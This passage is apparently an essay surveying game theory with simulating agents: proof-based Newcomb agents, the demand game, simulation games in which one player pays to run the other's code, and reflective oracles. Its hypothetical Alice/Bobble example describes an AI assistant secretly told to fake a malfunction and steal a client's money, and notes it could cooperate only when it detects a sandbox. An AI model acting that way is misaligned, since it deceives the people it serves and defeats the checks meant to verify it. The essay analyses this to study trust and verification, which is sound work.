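Once the agent knows what is in the opaque box, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent that the predictor could count on to take only the opaque box would have got $1,000,000.

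The Alignment Forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* describes a formal model due to Vladimir Slepnev. The agent in the model follows a version of *updateless decision theory*. Under this theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent should choose the best overall policy for responding to what it might observe, and then follow that policy whatever it observes. The model's agent chooses by searching for proofs. It first looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to the highest possible payoff, $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, and so on down the list of payoffs. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof, and takes both boxes if it finds none.

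The agent and the predictor use different axioms. The agent searches through all proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are stronger and can prove that PA is sound, meaning that it never proves anything false. But the predictor can only search proofs up to a certain length. So the agent has more computing power and the predictor has better axioms. The argument then goes as follows:

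1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can verify its whole run step by step. The agent can therefore prove what the predictor did.
2. If the predictor filled the box, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and takes both.
3. If the predictor left the box empty, the agent finds no proof of any payoff above $1,000. It does find a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,000, and again takes both.
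4. Steps 1 to 3 have a short proof in ZFC. The predictor finds it, concludes that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty.

Swapping the two proof systems reverses the result. Suppose the predictor searches all proofs in PA and the agent searches only ZFC proofs of limited length. The agent can no longer simulate the predictor, but it can prove that it will take one box if and only if PA proves that it will. From this it derives that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that taking both leads to $1,001,000. So it takes one box, which the predictor has filled because it found a proof that the agent would do this. The agent gets a thousand times as much as before with less computing power, because it can prove that the predictor is accurate but can't compute the prediction itself.

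Comments under the post partly defend the agent that fails. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so as far as this agent can tell, the predictor's reasoning might be worthless, and taking both boxes might then be right. But it is still troubling that the agent proves taking one box would yield nothing, when an agent that took one box for reasons the predictor could follow would have found a million dollars.

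### Asking for nine out of ten

A predictor in Newcomb's problem follows a fixed rule, but an opponent with goals can exploit the same weakness deliberately. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game, also devised by Slepnev, between a human and an updateless agent that can simulate her perfectly. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing.

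The human doesn't know how the agent works but has heard it is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1 to get something. So she writes 9, and the agent writes 1 as she expected.

Any two numbers that add up to 10 are an equilibrium, including an even split. The agent ends up with nearly the worst equilibrium for itself because it takes her demand of 9 as given. She demands 9 rather than 10 because at 10 the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0.

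Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that greater predictive power can harm an agent, and they suggest that the human's inability to predict gives her something like a first-mover advantage. I think her ignorance matters less than the agent's predictability. A program that only writes 9 would do equally well, and so would a second powerful predictor that had somehow settled on 9 before examining the agent. The human only needs to know that her opponent will see her number and best-respond to it.

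It is surprising that an updateless agent falls for this, since the theory is meant to let agents act as they would have committed to in advance. Soares and Fallenstein recommend this reasoning partly because it protects an agent against blackmail. But it helps only if the agent recognises that its policy influences the other player's actions. Here the agent finds a proof that the human writes 9, but no proof that she would have written something else if the agent were the kind that refuses.

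### Refusing to look and refusing to give way

Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulator always best-responds to what it learns, and they acknowledge that this limits their results. A simulator that could respond differently would have several defences.

In Chicken, an agent that refuses to look at the other driver's choice and goes straight can make her swerve, so that the agent gets 4 instead of 2. It can still look some of the time. If it looks with probability s and otherwise goes straight, she gets 2 from swerving and 1 + 3s from going straight, so she still swerves as long as s is below 1/3. In the demand game, refusing to look only restores the ordinary game, which has many equilibria. If the agent writes 5 without looking and the human still writes 9, both get nothing.

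This defence assumes that the simulator has given up looking before the other player acts, and that the other player knows it. Otherwise the other player has no reason to change her behaviour, and a simulator that secretly doesn't look gets only the disadvantages of not looking. As in the joint venture, a promise not to look isn't enough.

**Committing not to best-respond.** The simulator could instead keep its ability to predict the human and commit to a rule for responding to her. In the demand game, it might commit to write 5 if she writes 5 and 10 if she writes more. Writing more than 5 would then get her nothing, so she does best to write 5.

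A simulator with this power doesn't have to be fair. It could commit to write 9 if the human writes 1, and 10 if she writes anything else. She would then write 1 to get a dollar rather than nothing. This reverses the roles in the original outcome, but it works only if the simulator commits first and the human knows its rule. If she has already committed to 9 regardless of the simulator's rule, carrying out the rule just costs the simulator a dollar. Both players want to commit first, which can lead to a race.

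**Giving way some of the time.** A less drastic rule is to accept an unfair demand with a probability just low enough to make it unprofitable. Suppose the simulator considers 5 each fair. If it gives way to a demand for 9 with probability q, the human expects 9q, which is less than 5 as long as q is below 5/9. More generally, for any demand d above 5, it gives way with a probability just under 5/d:

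| Demand | Probability of giving way, just under | Simulator's expected payoff, just under |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/6 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 5/8 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 5/9 | 0.56 |

Each of these demands gives the human, on average, slightly less than the 5 she could get by asking for 5. The rule also makes agreement possible when the two honestly disagree about what is fair. If she thinks she deserves 6, they still reach a deal about five times in six, whereas a simulator that refused everything above 5 would never reach one.

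The same method works in Chicken. The simulator swerves whenever the other driver swerves, and when she goes straight, it swerves only with probability q. Going straight gives her 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q, which is less than the 3 she gets from swerving as long as q is below 2/3. Both drivers then swerve and get 3. If a crash gave each driver −100 instead of 1, the simulator could swerve up to about 99 per cent of the time when she goes straight and still deter her.

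In the commitment game, this defence is equivalent to looking only some of the time. A simulator that looks less than half the time and otherwise plays Down will answer Right with Up less than half the time. This has the same effect on the column player as a simulator that always looks but answers Right with Up less than half the time.

Giving way at random needs a commitment too. Once the human has written 9, the simulator would get a dollar by giving way for certain, rather than an expected 56 cents by following the random rule. The rule therefore has to be in place before she chooses, and she has to believe that the simulator will follow it. The random draw must also stay hidden from her, because if she could predict it, she would ask for 9 exactly when the simulator was going to give way.

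None of these defences changes the behaviour of an opponent that always writes 9, so whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how common such opponents are. Suppose a fraction f of the simulator's opponents always write 9, and the rest write 9 if they expect it to give way and 5 if they don't. A simulator that always gives way gets 1 from everyone. One that always refuses 9 gets 5(1 − f) on average, which is better as long as f is below 80 per cent. One that gives way to 9 with a probability just under 5/9 gets about 5(1 − f) + 0.56f, which is better than always giving way as long as f is below about 90 per cent.

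A program that always writes 9 doesn't respond to incentives, but the person who wrote it may. If they wrote it because simulators give way to it, a simulator known for refusing would have given them a reason to write a different program. If the 9 is there by accident, refusing only wastes money. The code can be identical in both cases, so the simulator can't tell them apart by simulating the program, however accurately.

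## Does paying to simulate a partner build trust?

In the games discussed so far, foresight has mostly helped one player at the other's expense. It can help both when they could make a profitable deal but one of them stays away for lack of trust. Kovařík and colleagues studied when this happens in a 2023 paper. The economist Felix Várdy had studied the same kind of game in 2004, but he asked how much a commitment is worth to the player who makes it, not whether both players gain.

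### Alice and Bobble

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have told it to defect, in which case it pretends to malfunction and takes the whole $150,000. Alice can trust Bobble or walk out. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

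| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Bobble defects with probability d, Alice's expected payoff from trusting is 25(1 − d) − 100d = 25 − 125d, which is positive only if d is below 20 per cent. But Bobble would always defect against someone who trusted it. So in every equilibrium Alice walks out, Bobble's probability of defecting is at least 20 per cent, and both get nothing.

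Bobble now shares some of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it is going to do. Kovařík and colleagues model this as a *simulation game*, which is the original game with one extra action for the simulator. Simulating gives the simulator the payoff of its best response to the other player's actual action, minus a fixed cost c. Alice's best response is to trust if she sees cooperation and walk out if she sees defection, so with c = 7 her new row is:

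| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulate** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

The model assumes that the code is genuine and that Bobble can't change it afterwards. It also assumes that the AI can't tell whether it is in the sandbox, since otherwise it could cooperate there and steal from the real account.

In the equilibrium where Alice and Bobble do business, Alice randomises over whether to simulate and Bobble over whether to cooperate. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save $7,000 by trusting it without simulating it, but if she never simulated it, Bobble would defect.

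Alice has to be indifferent between trusting blindly and simulating. If Bobble defects with probability d, trusting brings her 25 − 125d on average, and simulating brings her 25(1 − d) − 7 = 18 − 25d. The two are equal when 100d = 7, so d = 0.07.

Bobble also has to be indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating brings it 25 whether or not Alice simulates. Defecting brings 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. If she simulates with probability s, the two are equal when 150(1 − s) = 25, so she simulates with probability s = 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6.

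Alice then expects 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25 and Bobble expects 25, where both expected nothing before. Alice gets 8.75 less than she would if Bobble always cooperated and she never checked. She spends about 5.83 of this on simulation and loses the other 2.92 to Bobble's defections. Bobble robs her only about 1.2 per cent of the time, because it has to defect when she isn't checking.

Access to the code makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the equilibrium without trust also survives. If Bobble is almost sure to defect, Alice would almost certainly walk out after simulating, and she can walk out for free without simulating. Her expected payoff from simulating is 18 − 25d, which is negative when d, the probability that Bobble defects, exceeds 72 per cent. If Bobble defects at least that often, Alice walks out without simulating, and Bobble has no reason to change because it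 gets nothing either way. Even free simulation leaves an equilibrium in which Bobble always defects and Alice always walks out. Only a subsidy for simulating eliminates this equilibrium, because Alice would then always simulate and Bobble would do best to cooperate.

### What a lower price changes

The value of information of simulation is how much the simulator gains by responding to its partner's actual action instead of the probability of that action. For Alice, it depends on what she would do without simulating. If d, the probability that Bobble defects, is below 20 per cent, she would trust Bobble. A simulation then saves her 100 whenever Bobble is about to defect, so it is worth 100d on average. If d is above 20 per cent, she would walk out. A simulation then gains her 25 whenever Bobble is about to cooperate, so it is worth 25(1 − d) on average. The value is highest at d = 20 per cent,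 where it is 20.

If Alice simulates only some of the time, she must be indifferent between simulating and not simulating, so the value of the information must equal the cost. At a cost of 7, this happens at d = 7 per cent and d = 72 per cent, but only the lower figure gives an equilibrium with simulation. At 72 per cent, Alice would either simulate or walk out. Because she would never trust blindly, Bobble could profit only by cooperating. It would therefore always cooperate, which contradicts d = 72 per cent.

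The same calculation works for other costs below 20:

| Cost | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 of the time | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 5/6 of the time | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 5/6 of the time | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |

Above 20, simulation costs more than it can ever be worth, and only the equilibria without trust remain.

When simulation gets cheaper, Bobble defects less often, but Alice simulates at the same rate. Her rate has to leave Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't include her costs. Bobble defects less because a smaller risk of defection is now enough to make simulating worthwhile for Alice. Alice's rate would change if Bobble had more or less to gain by defecting. If Bobble stood to gain 300 by stealing instead of 150, Alice would have to simulate 11/12 of the time.

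Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in every finite two-player game. Equilibria can appear, disappear or change abruptly at a finite number of costs, called *breakpoints*. Between two breakpoints, each equilibrium continues, but the simulator's strategy stays constant while the simulated player's strategy changes linearly with the cost. As with Alice and Bobble, the simulated player's payoffs don't depend on the cost, so the simulator can keep her indifferent with the same probabilities. The simulator's payoff from simulating falls by one unit for each unit of cost, so the simulated player has to adjust her probabilities in proportion to keep the simulator indifferent.

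They also prove that an equilibrium of the original game is an equilibrium of the simulation game exactly when simulating costs at least as much as the simulator would gain by learning the other player's action in advance. If the simulated player's action is certain, simulation reveals nothing new, so the equilibrium remains at any non-negative cost. Equilibria in which she randomises disappear when the cost is low and return one by one as it rises.

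### When trust is the only obstacle

Kovařík and colleagues define a *generalised trust game* as one in which both players would do strictly better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action first. Alice and Bobble's game is an example because, if Bobble could commit to cooperating, Alice would trust it and each would get 25 instead of nothing.

In every generalised trust game, allowing simulation at a low enough cost creates an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than every equilibrium of the game without simulation. The proof assumes that when the simulator has several equally good responses to an action, they all give the simulated player the same payoff.

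Let b be the simulated player's best commitment and a the simulator's best response to it. This pair can't be an equilibrium of the original game, because it is strictly better than every equilibrium of that game. Since the simulator is best-responding, the simulated player must have another action, d, that gives her a higher payoff against a. In the trust game, d is defecting.

If the simulator sees d coming, however, she ends up worse off than with b, because b is her best commitment. She therefore gains from d when the simulator doesn't look and loses when it does. The simulator can make her indifferent by simulating with probability

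gain / (gain + loss).

For Bobble, the gain is 150 − 25 = 125 and the loss is 25, which again gives 5/6. If she has several tempting actions, the simulator has to simulate often enough to deter the one with the highest ratio of gain to loss. She can make the simulator indifferent in turn by playing d with a probability proportional to the cost. As the cost approaches zero, she almost always plays b, and the players' payoffs approach those they would get if she could commit to it. (She may also have several equally good commitments that call for different responses. The simulator then simulates every time.)

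The Prisoner's Dilemma is not a generalised trust game, because a player who commits first still does best by defecting. Neither player can trust the other, so letting just one simulate the other solves only half of the problem.

Newcomb's problem is closer to the trust game, as Kovařík and colleagues point out, and so is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker puzzle. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if he expects the man to pay on arrival. Once in town, the man no longer has a reason to pay. Like Bobble, the man would be better off if the driver could foresee him paying.

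### A price that is neither too low nor too high

In Alice and Bobble's game, both players can do best when simulation is free. In other games, such as the commitment game and the start-up with a password, one or both players would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use. In a more elaborate example that combines a trust problem with a need for privacy, simulation helps only at an intermediate price.

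Alice and Bob can each walk out and get nothing. If both stay, Bob picks one of two games. In the first, Alice has to guess a number he has chosen from a very long list, and the loser pays the winner 150. In the second, they work on a joint project worth 100 to each, but if Alice has simulated Bob, she knows his password and can steal his share, which gives her 200 and leaves him with nothing.

Without simulation, Bob would pick the guessing game, which Alice is almost certain to lose, so she walks out. If simulation is free, she wins the guessing game and robs him in the joint project, so Bob has nothing to gain by playing.

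Now suppose simulation costs 101. Stealing from Bob gains Alice only 100, which doesn't cover that cost, but simulating him in the guessing game gains her 300. In equilibrium, Alice simulates a quarter of the time. Bob picks the joint project almost every time and the guessing game once in 200 times, just often enough to make a simulation worth 101 on average. (Kovařík and colleagues print 1/400, but 100 + 200p has to equal 101, where p is the probability that Bob picks the guessing game.) Alice gets nearly 99 and Bob gets 75.

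Bob loses his other 25 because Alice robs him whenever she simulates and finds him working on the project. He would therefore gain if the guessing game were riskier. If he stood to lose 350 in it instead of 150, Alice would need to simulate only one time in eight to deter him, and he would get 87.5.

### How hard it is to find out whether simulation helps

These examples show that it is worth working out a game's equilibria before giving anyone the ability to simulate. This is easy for a large class of games, those with generic payoffs (no two are equal and there are no other coincidences among them) and a simulation cost that is positive but below the first breakpoint above zero. Kovařík and colleagues prove that each player uses at most two actions in any equilibrium of such a game. If the simulator simulates at all, it mixes simulating with one ordinary action, while the simulated player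 mixes a baseline action with one deviation.

This leaves few combinations to check. Each action of the simulated player has only one best response, and each response can be paired with only one baseline action, the best of the actions to which it is the best response. Each such pair has at most two deviations, one that is better when the simulator doesn't simulate and one that is better when it does. A computer can therefore find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. For two-player games in general, nobody knows an efficient way to find even one equilibrium.

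The condition on payoffs rules out many games played in several steps, because different plans can lead to the same ending and therefore the same payoffs. In the trust game, for example, walking out gives both players 0 whatever the AI would have done.

Without this condition, solving a simulation game can be as hard as solving any two-player game. Kovařík and colleagues show this by putting an arbitrary game inside a trust game, so that the players play it whenever one trusts and the other defects. Defection happens with some probability in every equilibrium with simulation, so finding such an equilibrium also requires solving the inner game.

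It is also hard to tell whether simulation helps. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is *co-NP-hard* to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game. This means that a fast general method for deciding it would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof builds a new game around an arbitrary one. The players end up playing the arbitrary game without simulation, but with it they reach an outcome worth a fixed amount x to the simulator and more to the other player than anything in the arbitrary game. Simulation is then an improvement for both exactly when the arbitrary game has no equilibrium worth more than x to the simulator, and checking for such an equilibrium was already known to be hard.

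### How randomisation destroys trust

So far, Alice could see exactly what the AI was about to do. In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues let her learn only the probabilities. Bob sends a robot to act for him, and the robot can use random numbers that she can't predict. The payoffs are slightly different:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

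Simulation costs 2. If it revealed the robot's exact action, the earlier reasoning would apply. Alice would simulate 80 per cent of the time and the robot would defect 2 per cent of the time. On average, Alice would get 17.6 and the robot would get 20.

With mixed-strategy simulation, Bob can cheat more subtly. He could send a robot that cooperates 99 per cent of the time instead of one that always cooperates. If Alice simulated this robot, she would still trust it, because she would still expect a profit. Bob would gain from the occasional theft whether she simulated or not.

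The same argument applies at 98 and 97 per cent. If the robot cooperates with probability q, Alice expects 20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100 from trusting it. This covers the simulation cost of 2 only if q is at least 102/120, or 85 per cent. But once Alice has simulated the robot, she has spent the 2 whatever she does next, so she will trust the robot if she expects at least 0 from doing so. Bob can therefore lower q to 100/120, or about 83.3 per cent. A robot that cooperates this often gives Bob an average of about 33.3 when Alice trusts it, compared with 20 from one that always cooperates.

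At that rate, however, Alice expects 0 from trusting the robot, or −2 after paying for the simulation. If Bob sends a less cooperative robot, she walks out after simulating it and still loses 2. He never sends a more cooperative one, so she can't profit from simulating and doesn't do it. That leaves the original game, in which Bob defects against anyone who trusts him, so Alice walks out and both get nothing.

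This happens whenever the cost is positive, however small. Bob might offer to pay for the simulation, but Kovařík and colleagues doubt that he could bring its cost to zero. Even if he paid Alice to do it, she would be tempted to skimp on the work and keep some of the money.

Bob's ability to randomise hurts him as well as Alice. If he could build only robots that don't randomise, mixed-strategy simulation would reveal their exact actions, and he would get 20. It would also help if Alice could commit in advance to walk out on any robot that cooperates less than 95 per cent of the time, much as a simulator in the demand game can commit to refusing unfair demands. Bob would then have a reason to send a robot that cooperates 95 per cent of the time, and Alice would have something to gain by simulating. The model rules this out by assuming that she best-responds to whatever she learns.

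Kovařík and colleagues prove that the collapse extends beyond these payoffs. Suppose the simulator acts first, the simulated player sees that action before responding, and no available response is worse for both players than another. Mixed-strategy simulation then never creates an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than every original equilibrium. The trust game has this form because it makes no difference whether the robot acts at the same time as Alice or after she has decided to trust it.

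The proof generalises Bob's trick. A robot that can see the simulator's action can respond to one action just well enough to make it the simulator's best option, and to all the others as harshly as the rules allow. Bob can use this to push the simulator down to the payoff it could guarantee itself without simulating, so the simulator won't pay to simulate.

### Partial trust

The collapse depends on Alice having only two options. Suppose she can also trust Bob partially, by secretly registering her business somewhere with higher taxes and more secure banks. There is less profit to share, but also less for the robot to steal, and the robot can't tell how much she is trusting it. Her two earlier options keep their payoffs, with trusting now called full trust, and the new option adds a row:

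| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Partial trust** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |

Bob again wants to lower the robot's cooperation rate q as far as he can without losing Alice's full trust. But she now has a better alternative than walking out. Full trust brings her 120q − 100 and partial trust brings her 10q − 25(1 − q) = 35q − 25. She prefers full trust only if 85q is at least 75, so Bob has to stop at 75/85, or about 88.2 per cent. (The first version of the paper and the published one both misprint this fraction as (100 − 25)/(20 − 10), and give 88.3 per cent.)

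Alice expects about 5.9 from fully trusting such a robot, so a simulation that costs 2 can now be worthwhile. Bob expects about 29.4 if she trusts it fully but only 11.8 if she trusts it partially, so he doesn't go below 88.2 per cent, even though Alice would still trust it partially down to about 71 per cent.

There is then an equilibrium in which Bob usually sends the 88.2 per cent robot but occasionally sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates the robot, then trusts it fully if it is the first kind and walks out if it is the second. When she doesn't simulate, she trusts partially.

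Its exact numbers make each player indifferent between their options. Against the mostly cooperative robot, full and partial trust are equally good for Alice, so simulating helps her only when Bob has sent the defector, by saving her a loss of 25. To make simulating worth its cost of 2, he has to send the defector 2/25, or 8 per cent, of the time. Let s be the probability that she simulates. The mostly cooperative robot brings Bob 29.4s + 11.8(1 − s) and the defector brings him 25(1 − s). These are equal when s is about 0.31. Alice then expects about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, so both profit. This works for any simulation cost below about 4.8.

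Both still do worse than the 17.6 and 20 they would again get if Alice could see the robot's exact action. Mixed-strategy simulation restores some trust here, but Alice keeps only a small part of the gains.

Kovařík and colleagues extend this to a whole class of games. The simulated player can cooperate or defect, and the simulator can walk out or choose from a range of trust levels, where more trust means more profit for both but also a greater loss if the other player defects. Mixed-strategy simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both under two conditions:

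- Some lower level of trust must offer the simulator a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust does. In the example, the ratio is 10/25 for partial trust and only 20/100 for full trust.
- Full trust with cooperation must be valuable enough to the simulated player that she won't settle for a lower level of trust.

The first condition excludes options that give the simulator no real protection. If the robot could steal 60 under partial trust instead of 25, Alice would do better by tossing a coin between full trust and walking out, which has the same average gain of 10 but an average loss of only 50. Bob could then go down to 83.3 per cent again, and simulating would no longer be worthwhile.

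### Coordination and privacy

Mixed-strategy simulation can also help players who need to coordinate before trust becomes an issue. In a pure coordination game, for example, two people want to choose the same café and get nothing if they choose different ones. When simulating reduces a player's payoff only slightly, it adds equilibria that are better than both players choosing at random among all the cafés. But the players could do at least as well without simulation by settling on a good café, so simulation doesn't make new gains possible.

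Simulation helps when the players need to trust each other as well as coordinate. In an example from the 2024 paper, Alice and Bob each choose one of two projects or opt out. A player who opts out gets 1, and one who chooses a project alone gets 0. If they choose the same project, they play a trust game in which each gets 20 if both cooperate. If Alice trusts Bob and he defects, he gets 40 and she gets −99. If she walks out instead, Bob gets −99, and she gets 9 in the first project or 10 in the second.

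Without simulation, Bob would defect in either project, so Alice would walk out and leave him with −99. He therefore opts out, she does too, and they get 1 each.

With simulation, Bob still lowers his cooperation rate until trusting him is only as good for Alice as walking out. But she now gets 9 or 10 by walking out, far more than by opting out at the start, so she can still gain from a project. Bob cooperates about 90.8 per cent of the time in the first project and 91.6 per cent in the second, so he slightly prefers the first and Alice the second.

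This small disagreement gives Alice a reason to simulate. In equilibrium, Bob usually chooses her favourite project but sometimes chooses his own, and simulating tells her which one to join. It also deters Bob from sending a robot that defects more often, since she would walk out on it and leave him with −99. If simulating takes 2 off Alice's payoff, Bob chooses his own favourite about 22 per cent of the time and she simulates about 99 per cent of the time. Alice's expected payoff is then about 7.8 and Bob's is about 21.7, compared with 1 each without simulation.

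Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation helps in all games of this kind if the players have different favourite projects and the simulated player loses enough when the simulator leaves.

Kovařík and colleagues also use the password from the start-up example to build a game in which mixed-strategy simulation helps but pure-strategy simulation doesn't. They start from the partial-trust game, let Bob refuse to take part, and add a password that protects his profits. If Alice can see his exact choices, she can steal from him, so Bob refuses and both end up worse off than if she had walked out. If she can see only probabilities, his money is safe, and she can still learn from simulation how often the robot will cooperate. They can then reach a profitable equilibrium much like the one in the partial-trust game.

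## Can two players simulate each other perfectly?

In the previous sections, only one player could simulate the other. If both can, their simulations may never finish, and in some games their predictions cannot both be correct.

### The regress

Suppose Alice's program starts by running Bob's program to find out what it will do, and Bob's starts by running Alice's. Alice's computer runs a copy of Bob's program, which runs a copy of hers, which runs another copy of his, and so on. No copy ever chooses an action, however fast the computer is. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, find the same loop in *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by reasoning about what the opponent would expect him to think.

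The regress comes from predicting a program by running it, and one can often tell what a program will do without running it. A program whose only instruction is "defect" will defect, and one written to cooperate with exact copies of itself will cooperate when it meets one. Programs can also avoid the loop by searching for proofs about each other, or by stopping with some probability at each level of simulation.

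### The contradiction

In matching pennies, two deterministic players cannot both predict each other correctly and best-respond, whatever prediction method they use. The row player wants the coins to match, and the column player wants them to differ. If the row player shows heads, the column player predicts this and shows tails. But then the row player predicts tails and shows tails, which contradicts the assumption that they show heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction.

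This problem does not arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken. Two players who correctly predict each other's actions and best-respond to them are, by definition, in a pure-strategy equilibrium, and both games have at least one. So it is impossible for best-responding players to predict each other's actions in exactly those games that have no such equilibrium.

A more general argument shows that no program can predict all others. It is a *diagonal argument*, like the one Alan Turing used in 1936 to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever finish.

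1. Suppose there is a program P that reads any program's code, always finishes, and correctly reports which side of a coin the program will show, if it shows one.
2. Write a program D that runs P on D's own code and then shows the opposite side to the one P reports. (A standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can get hold of its own code.)
3. Since P always finishes, D does show a side.
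4. If P reports heads, D shows tails, and if P reports tails, D shows heads. Either way P is wrong about D, so there can be no such P.

This rules out a single predictor that is right about every program, but it doesn't make any particular program unpredictable. D always shows the same side, and anyone with enough time can run it and see which. The argument also requires D to be able to run P, so P may still be right about every program that lacks the time or memory to do that, which is why one-sided simulation is possible. The argument also doesn't cover a predictor that sometimes gives no answer, or one that gives only probabilities.

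Ken Binmore ran into this problem in 1987 when he proposed that players swap encodings of their programs. He concluded that a machine could perfectly predict opponents whose design it knew, but not while also playing against them. Luca Anderlini's *Some Notes on Church's Thesis and the Theory of Games* (1990) proved that no Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can play every game correctly. David Canning's *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (1992) showed that no machine can best-respond to every opponent. Canning also looked for narrower classes of games and opponents for which rational play is still possible.

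More powerful machines don't help either. In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers a certain type of question in one step, even if no program can answer it. A machine with an oracle that determines whether programs finish could predict any ordinary program. But Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that it couldn't predict every other machine with the same oracle.

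### Reflective oracles

They propose an oracle of a different kind. A machine can ask it whether the probability that some machine outputs 1 is greater than p, and the machine in question may use the oracle too. The oracle is *reflective* if it follows three rules:

- If the probability is above p, the answer is yes.
- If the probability is below p, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random, with any odds.

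The third rule defeats the diagonal argument. Take a machine that queries whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let x be the probability of a yes, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above ½, the answer would always be yes, making 1 − x equal to 0. If 1 − x were below ½, the answer would always be no, making 1 − x equal to 1. The only consistent value is x = ½, where the third rule allows a random answer.

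Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies these rules for all machines and all values of p at once. Their proof uses a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

With such an oracle, a player can choose a best response without running the other player's program. Suppose her actions are 0 and 1, and her expected payoffs from them are u₀ and u₁, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. She describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

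(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

which is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. She asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. The machine she describes refers to the other player's program, which refers to hers. But each program makes only one query, so both finish and there is no regress.

In matching pennies, let winning be worth 1 and losing 0, and let action 1 be heads. If the column player shows heads with probability q, the row player gets q from heads and 1 − q from tails. The formula then gives q, so she is in effect asking whether q is above ½. If she shows heads with probability p, the formula gives 1 − p for the column player, so he is asking whether p is below ½. If q were above ½, she would always show heads, so he would always show tails and q would be 0, which is a contradiction. If q were below ½, she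 would always show tails, so he would always show heads and q would be 1, which is also a contradiction. So q must be ½, and by the same reasoning so must p. Both players toss fair coins, as in the game's only equilibrium, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

This works in every finite game. A player takes the better action for certain if there is one, and randomises only between equally good actions, as a Nash equilibrium requires. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' probabilities form an equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective for the questions the players ask. They also prove that every equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle.

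In Chicken, therefore, the same pair of programs can lead the row player to swerve, the column player to swerve, or both to randomise, depending on the reflective oracle. The theory explains how two players can have correct beliefs about each other, but not why they arrive at one equilibrium rather than another.

A reflective oracle in effect gives both players mixed-strategy simulation. A player can estimate the other's probabilities as closely as she likes by asking the oracle about different values of p, but she can't find out which action he will draw, because the oracle's random answers are independent of each other. The players still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even against copies of themselves, because in this model they are causal decision theorists who take each other's probabilities as given.

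No program can compute a reflective oracle. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, prove that at least one is *limit-computable*. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the oracle's answers, although there is no way to tell how close they are.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Now suppose the players don't have each other's programs and have to learn about each other by playing the same game repeatedly. A *Bayesian* player begins with a *prior*, a probability for each strategy the other might be using, and updates it after every round. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that the play of such players comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium if each best-responds to its beliefs and each prior gives the other's true strategy a nonzero probability. They called the second condition a *grain of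 truth*.

This condition is hard to satisfy because the other player is also best-responding to beliefs. The strategies the players consider possible must include the best responses to beliefs about those same strategies. Otherwise, each player plays a strategy the other has ruled out.

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example in which each player's best response is a strategy the other already considers possible. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. Once anyone has defected, the best response is to defect forever too. Before that, a player only has to decide when to defect first, if at all, so the best response is always another strategy of the same type. But a best response may lie outside the set of strategies the players consider possible if that set also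 includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

Leike and colleagues use a far larger set, which contains every strategy that a machine with a given reflective oracle can compute. It has a grain of truth for three reasons:

1. All of these machines can go on one list, so a prior can give each of them some probability. If a machine might never finish, the oracle assigns its missing probability to the possible outputs.
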